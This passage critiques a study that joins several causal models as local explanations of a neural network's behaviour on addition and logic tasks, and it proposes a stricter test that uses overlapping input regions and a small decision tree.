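Joining models helped most when the required faithfulness was high. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single models covered at most about half of the inputs when every intervention had to succeed, while one pair of models covered 75% and another 88%. At a required faithfulness of 80%, single models already covered all the inputs, so joining them gained nothing. The procedure starts with the best single model and only adds inputs, so a combination can't cover less than that model, and only the size of the gain is informative.

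The study had no overlaps on which to measure agreement, because its procedure assigns each input to only one causal model. The procedure also scores only interventions between inputs assigned to the same model, so the joined model's accuracy is unknown when values from an input assigned to one model replace those of an input assigned to another.

Whether the joined model counts as a global explanation depends on the rule that chooses between its parts. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a short rule based on the size of $x$, which could reasonably belong to an explanation class. But their procedure returns a list of inputs, which can take up to about 1,585 bits for 1,000 addition problems and three causal models. The list doesn't explain why the network would treat two problems differently. If an explanation class allows lists this long, almost any set of local explanations can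 be joined.

The existing intervention results would support a stricter test. Each causal model could keep all the inputs on which it works, including those that another model also explains, so that the regions overlap. All the models give the right sum without interventions, so one would compare them by their success on interventions between shared inputs. A small decision tree, trained on half of the problems, could then use $x$, $y$ and $z$ to choose a causal model for each problem. If the causal models work on their own regions and pass the comparison on the overlaps, but no tree of the allowed size chooses well on the other half of the problems, the models do not combine within that class of trees.
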